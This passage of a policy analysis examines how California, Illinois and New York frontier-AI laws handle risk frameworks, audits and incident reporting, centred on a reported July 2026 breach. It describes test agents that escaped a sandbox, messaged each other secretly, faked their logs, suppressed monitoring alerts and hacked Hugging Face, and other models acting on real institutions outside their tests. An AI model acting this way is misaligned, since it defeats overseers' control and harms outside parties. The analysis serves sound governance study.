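| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | September 22, 2025 | 7 |

These dates show that SB 53 was not yet a legal requirement, but it could still have been an influence. The bill was before the legislature for most of 2025, and the EU published its Code of Practice in July. A company revising its framework that summer could have taken both into account.

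The clearest changes after the laws are in the compliance documents. OpenAI adopted California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion, which are far from its own. OpenAI and Anthropic both now list harmful manipulation. The EU Code is the likelier reason, because it names manipulation as a specified risk and California's conduct list does not include it. OpenAI's descriptions of cyber and weapons risks also closely follow the Code's wording. The laws seem to have made the companies' lists longer and more alike.

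The reasons given for OpenAI's largest recent changes do not depend on a statute. In July 2026, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI began rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* the following month, after concluding that Astra might have reached the critical level for cyber capability. OpenAI also made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing power. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented the measures as part of a broader tightening of standards as models grow more capable, and not just as a reaction to the breach.

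One of the changes OpenAI made after the Hugging Face incident comes close to a test across domains. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape their test environment, reach the live internet, and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. The models could succeed through any mix of hacking, deception and cooperation, and the testers don't have to decide in advance which domain they will use. However, this tests whether the models stay contained, not whether they could contribute to more than 50 deaths.

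OpenAI still rates its models by domain. In November 2026, it released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers and rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, up from "High" for the previous version, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The rating doesn't measure what a customer could do by using GPT-6 Cyber together with a general model that is better at chemistry.

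None of these documents describes a combined assessment that a company made because of a statute. This is weak evidence that no such assessment exists, since a developer could have redacted it or sent it to the state confidentially, and OpenAI's compliance document is only a public summary of the framework it uses for the EU Code. It is better evidence of what the laws have achieved in public, because almost a year after SB 53 took effect, a reader of these documents still could not learn whether OpenAI or Anthropic would catch a pathway like the gas attack.

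### What an Illinois auditor can check

SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to check whether it follows its framework, but Illinois' SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. This requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published under the Act.

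The auditor can check whether the developer followed its framework. If the developer promised in it that the chemistry and security teams would review each model together, the auditor can ask for records of the meetings. It is less clear whether the auditor can also judge if the framework covers enough.

The Act's main audit provision favors a narrow reading of the audit's scope. It calls for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", and that section, like SB 53, requires developers to describe thresholds they choose themselves. The audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes the scope in the same terms. The Act doesn't expressly require auditors to judge whether the thresholds are low enough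 or the scenarios broad enough, so an auditor could confirm that a developer followed its framework without mentioning that the framework omits an important scenario.

Other parts of the Act support a broader audit. The section that the auditor checks also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor may have to consider whether a claim of low risk is misleading when the developer has tested each domain only separately. The auditor must also have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, which would hardly be necessary for checking documents against a list.

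The Act also lets developers comply by following an equivalent federal law, but only if that law requires audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks" that are at least as strict as those in Illinois. This wording suggests legislators expected Illinois auditors to examine the assessment itself as well as the paperwork.

On the most defensible reading, an auditor could report a deviation if a framework gave no way to relate its thresholds to the harm in the Act's definition, because the developer would not have described thresholds for catastrophic risk at all. The auditor probably could not fail a developer that explained its separate thresholds and kept to them.

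An auditor can do more through the review of internal controls. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the Act does not define "internal controls", but the review must cover how the company designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for implementing its framework. The auditor could therefore report that nobody is responsible for pathways between domains.

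Outsiders can find it hard to establish even basic facts, such as whether a developer still has a team assessing catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains. An auditor with access to staff and records could settle the question.

The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report, and it can redact for the same reasons as in California. DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see the unredacted version. But the Act exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" the state from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected the state to hold one sometimes.

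The penalties could also discourage ambitious frameworks. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and violations include a developer's failure to follow its own framework. A developer that promises to assess combined pathways and then misses a deadline therefore breaks the law, which it could have avoided by not making the promise.

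A provision in both the California and Illinois laws works against this incentive by requiring developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". If a few companies start assessing combined pathways and their audit reports show it, the others will eventually have to explain how they have responded.

### Writing combined pathways into a framework

A developer can start from the updated example framework that METR (2025) released into the public domain, which is based on the final EU Code. Under this framework, the developer decides whether each risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable, and looks for risks beyond the specified ones. A rule on combined pathways would fit naturally in the judgment about overall risk, provided that it specifies what the developer will do.

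A commitment like "We will consider interactions between risks" is hard to check because almost any conversation would satisfy it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 version, similarly calls that document's standard for safeguards at the "High" level "super vague" and says it is very unclear how much assurance against misuse would be enough. An auditor would also have difficulty deciding whether a developer had done enough to meet such a standard.

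A rule that an auditor could check might work as follows. Before each release, staff from at least two domain teams start from an incident with more than 50 casualties and write ten scenarios in which the model helps cause it through more than one risk domain. They estimate each attack's chance of success with and without the model. If the model at least triples that chance in any realistic scenario, the developer applies the safeguards it would use for a model over a threshold in one of the domains. The system card then reports the number of scenarios, the domains involved and the result, without describing the attacks.

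This rule would have given any developer a reasonable chance of catching the gas attack, since people working back from 50 deaths in a crowded building would probably think of the alarm. The number ten is arbitrary, and a team could fill its quota with weak scenarios, but an auditor could read them and report that they were weak. Requiring a joint review whenever a model reached Tier 1 in two domains would be simpler, but OpenAI's Tier 1 includes models that are no more useful than public sources. Nearly every model would qualify, so the review could quickly become a formality.

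### Signs that a framework leaves out combined pathways

No single sign on this list proves that a developer ignored combined pathways, because the developer may have kept its assessment confidential. Several signs together would justify asking the developer whether it assessed those pathways.

- The framework gives a figure for severe harm but never uses it to set or explain a threshold.
- Every threshold belongs to one domain, and no rule covers a model that falls just short of several.
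- A rule that mentions two domains applies only when the model is over the threshold in both.
- The threat models end when someone has made a weapon or broken into a system, and do not continue to the number of people hurt.
- The attackers in each scenario have only one kind of expertise.
- The developer left out a domain, such as persuasion, because it would rarely cause severe harm by itself.
- The system card reports that the model is below the threshold in each category but makes no claim about the overall risk.
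- The developer tested its safeguards separately in each domain, and never checked whether one jailbreak defeats all of them.
- The developer assessed each of its models alone, although customers can use several of them together.
- The assessment of internal use covers a model that escapes, but not an employee or thief who misuses it.
- The developer updates its framework when its own models improve, but not when an incident elsewhere reveals a new pathway.
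- No named person or team is responsible for pathways that cross domains.
- The notes on redactions never mention scenarios that involve more than one domain.
- The auditor's report confirms that the developer ran the tests it had promised, and does not discuss how the developer chose them.

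## What the July 2026 Hugging Face breach showed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks, and had confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no open route to the internet. According to OpenAI, the agents reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test.

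METR and another research group, Redwood Research, later investigated with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board where agents left each other secret messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their own activity logs. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, which seemed related to hacking tests.

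The public can learn more from these findings about the agents than about OpenAI. The company limited the investigators to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

The breach combined cyberattack and loss of control, which developers usually assess separately. The agents used their hacking skill to escape the sandbox and could then use it on a real company. A hacking test inside a secure sandbox would have shown only that they could attack practice targets, while a containment test on agents that were poor hackers might have shown no escape.

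### Two listed acts and too little harm

The breach arguably met two items on SB 53's conduct list. Item C is easier to establish, because the agents evaded their developer's control. Item B covers a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's staff had told the agents to hack, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI would have a hard time arguing that it was supervising the test throughout, because Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

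But nobody was hurt, and no one has reported a loss anywhere near $1 billion, so the harm was far below the threshold even though the model's conduct probably fitted two items. This differs from the gas attack, where the harm exceeded the threshold but the model's conduct fitted no item.

A developer still has to consider in its framework what similar agents might do to a hospital or a power company. Before July, it might have argued that nobody could foresee hundreds of test agents escaping and attacking an outside company together, but that argument would be hard to make now.

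### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 has a separate term, "critical safety incident", for events that a developer must report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. When an incident puts people in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt, the developer has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The text in AGORA lists four kinds of incident.

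| Kind of incident | Harm required | Hugging Face breach | Gas attack with 80 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft | Death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt | No, because nobody tampered with the weights |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Harm on the scale of the catastrophic-risk definition, on the natural reading | No, because the harm was too small | No, because the model's conduct met no item in full |
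| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt | No, because the model stayed under its user's control |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the episode must show materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable | No, because the model did not deceive its developer |

The right-hand column shows how much the incident list depends on the conduct list. A developer whose model had helped kill 80 people would have no duty to tell the state, but a developer that lost control of a model would have to report it if one person broke an arm as a result.

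The Hugging Face breach does not fit easily into the category for catastrophic risk. The statute defines that risk as a risk of harm on the scale of its figures of 50 people and $1 billion, so the risk more naturally materializes when harm on that scale occurs. A lawyer for the state could still argue that the risk began to materialize when the agents escaped, and that the category requires only "harm", without repeating the figures.

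She has a better argument under the deception category. If the agents faked their logs to get around OpenAI's monitoring, they used deception against their developer. The statute excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. KQED writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local writes that the reporting duty covers only events outside an evaluation. Both describe a broader exclusion than the one in the statute, which covers only deception in tests designed to elicit it.

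She would still have to show that the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack on a real company, which is strong evidence. OpenAI could answer that the agents were seeking test answers and reached only five datasets. It could add that the main model involved was an internal one with reduced safeguards, so the episode is weaker evidence about the models it sells.

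The state did not think OpenAI had to report the hack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". In these remarks, neither official explained why the deception category did not apply. The hearing took place about two weeks before METR and Redwood published their report, so Snow may not have known about the faked logs.

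At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders would find it hard to tell, because if a company decides that an event falls short of the definition, it files nothing and the state has no report to check.

### Near misses

The framework duty covers harm that might happen, but developers mostly have to report incidents only after harm has occurred. A developer may therefore have no duty to tell the state when a pathway it had to plan for in its framework almost leads to disaster.

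*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents more broadly, to include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. The gas attack would have been a near miss if the alarm had worked and everyone had got out unhurt. It would also have been a strong warning that the model was helping with both parts of such a plot.

Near misses are especially useful for understanding combined pathways because completed disasters are so rare. In the earlier three-step example, a model raises the chances of success to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, and groups make five attempts a year. A disaster would happen about once every 12.5 years, but 8% of attempts, or about one every 2.5 years, would reach the last step. A regulator that heard about those attempts could learn that groups were completing both of the first two steps long before anyone died.

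Reports of failed attempts would also supply some of the data that risk analysts lack. The reports could show how often people who complete one step go on to the next, which is the conditional probability required for the calculation.

California will collect little of this information under SB 53. From January 1, 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the state is right about the threshold, the Hugging Face breach doesn't belong in that summary.

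Companies can disclose near misses voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, but outsiders don't know how many they leave out. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach on November 16. According to IBTimes UK, his complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators about more than 80. No court has ruled on that claim. The larger figure covers losses of control during testing, and most of them may not have been successful attacks.

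### Would a lower threshold flood regulators?

A regulator can reasonably worry about receiving too many reports. Developers run huge numbers of agents in tests meant to find bad behavior. If every broken rule triggered a report, a small state office could spend its time on trivial events and overlook a serious one. Companies afraid of penalties would probably also report anything doubtful.

The alleged figure of 80 suggests that the state could manage reports of serious losses of control. If five companies each had that many, it would receive 400 reports, which a small team could read. But the total would depend heavily on how companies counted incidents. The Hugging Face breach could count as one incident or as 700, one for each agent that took part. The number may also rise quickly, since Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents to become more frequent and more consequential as models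 improve.

Their report for the Carnegie Endowment treats triage, or sorting reports by urgency, as one of the early design choices California has to make. The state could require a fast report when a model affects systems or people outside the company, and a short periodic log of other events. That would give it a record of near misses without having to investigate each one urgently. A filter based on how far an event progressed would also suit combined pathways better than one based on injuries, because the injuries come last.

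A broader duty could also make companies less candid. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that a frank report may explain what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which can help prevent the next incident but can also help someone suing the company. The California lawsuit gives companies a reason to worry, because Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

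SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but it doesn't bar the state from using them in court. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends trying out safe harbors to encourage early and honest reports. A safe harbor protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets certain conditions. Legislators would have to write those conditions so that a company that had ignored months of warnings couldn't escape liability by reporting the result promptly.

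Bonta's case also shows that the state can act without a reportable incident. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that inadequate security and monitoring created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither law has a 50-casualty threshold. But a lawsuit four months after an attack is a poor substitute for a timely report, and this one would not have begun if nobody had disclosed the breach.

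### New York, Illinois and the older bills

Neither New York's RAISE Act nor Illinois' SB 315 was in force in July 2026, so neither could have required a report. Both laws share California's definition of catastrophic risk, so any reporting duty that depends on such a risk having materialized would require far more harm than the breach caused. GovAI concludes that the reporting rules in US states and the EU fall short. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the breach, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

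Before its amendment, New York's RAISE Act defined a safety incident in a way that depended less on harm. The definition included events, such as a model acting autonomously without a user's request, that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Developers had 72 hours to report an incident. SB 1047 had a very similar definition. A model that escaped and attacked a company without hurting anyone could have met either definition if the episode showed an increased risk of critical harm.

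This supports a claim by Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. In September he told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, because there were several ways to trigger it. He was more critical of the veto than he had been in July, when the breach became public and he told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong but that the work was not finished. He is probably right that SB 1047 would have required the breach to be reported. It is harder to show that the breach was itself a critical harm, since that required mass casualties, $500 million in damage or something comparably grave.

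Wiener was criticizing the veto more than making a proposal. California could restore SB 1047's incident definition without restoring the rest of the bill. It could keep SB 53's harm threshold for frameworks and use a lower one for reports.

### What the proposed repairs would change

#### OpenAI's amendment

In August 2026, OpenAI called for California to strengthen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI proposed requiring that models be monitored for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defined these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

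This definition fits the Hugging Face breach closely and doesn't require anyone to be hurt. The word "could" would also cover some failed attacks. But OpenAI's wording calls for monitoring, and a company could monitor its models well without telling the state what it found. The amendment would need a reporting duty to close the gap the breach exposed.

The definition is also narrow. It covers attacks on third parties, so it would exclude an agent that sabotaged its own developer's safety research. The proposal would do little about the gas attack, because the plotters used a finished model and the proposed monitoring covers training and evaluation.

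#### Broader reporting of near misses

GovAI goes further, recommending mandatory reporting of near misses, including those during training, evaluation and internal use, and independent investigations of the most serious ones. It also recommends specifying what data developers must preserve and requiring more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions to their source. The last two measures matter when an attack crosses several organizations. Hugging Face could see the intrusion and OpenAI could see its own test, but for several days nobody connected the two.

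The federal government has adopted part of this approach in voluntary guidance. In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. According to Hoefer, the guidance defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance defines near misses separately and sets up channels for sharing information about both.

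Hoefer applies this definition to an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them. The episode would fall outside all of SB 53's harm-based categories, even though the model left a test and acted on a real institution.

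The guidance has its own gap for combined pathways. It does not count actions directed by an attacker as the primary cause of a control incident, so it would not capture a failed gas attack by people who had used a model for help. A record built from these reports would contain many cases that combine hacking with loss of control, but very few that combine hacking with chemical weapons.

California could give the October guidance some legal force without passing a new law. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that then chose to comply through the federal document would violate state law if it failed to meet that document's standards. But the October guidance focuses on agents that cross a boundary by themselves, so the office might not find it equivalent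 for incidents such as the theft of a model's weights.

#### California's recommendations

The Carnegie report, published on November 10, defends SB 53 as a first step but calls on California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Governor Newsom had already issued an executive order in September asking state agencies how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, including hacks like the one in July, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

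The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated November 16, and Newsom presented it two days later. Its recommendations include broader incident reporting and a reporting deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that companies would have to develop verified plans to contain and shut down their models.

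The broader definition would matter more than the shorter deadline. A 48-hour limit makes no difference to an event that nobody has to report, and it can't help much if the 48 hours start only when the company discovers the event. In another case that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and the police heard about it in early October, so better monitoring would have saved far more time than a faster report.

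The state also wants the power to order an immediate shutdown. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying an Anadolu Agency report, says officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and the developer could challenge the order in court. After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance.

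Officials could use this power before anyone was hurt, which makes near-miss reports much more valuable. Without them, the state would often learn about the danger from the company's announcement or from a victim. The recommendations have no legal force until the Legislature acts, and its members can introduce new bills starting December 7.

If legislators write the new reporting duty around loss of control alone, it will cover another breach like the one at Hugging Face but not a near miss in which people use a model to combine several risk domains. They could cover both by requiring a report when a model materially contributes to a serious attempt at harm that could have exceeded the legal threshold, whether or not the attempt succeeds and whichever domains it involves. To keep the number of reports down, they could limit the duty to attempts that the developer has good evidence were real,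 which would exclude a user merely asking an alarming question.

#### The reworked FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill would require frontier model developers to report safety incidents.

Trahan has since been reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. As of December 1, 2026, the newest account is from Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. It would override only the state laws that are less stringent than the federal one, instead of all three.

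That last change would let California adopt a broader reporting duty without a weaker federal standard overriding it. It could also lead to disputes over what counts as less stringent. Suppose California required reports within 48 hours but only for loss of control, while the federal law allowed a week but covered every kind of near miss. A court might have to decide whether to compare the two laws as a whole or one provision at a time. Congress could avoid the problem by stating that the federal rules are a minimum and that developers must also meet any state requirement that goes beyond them.
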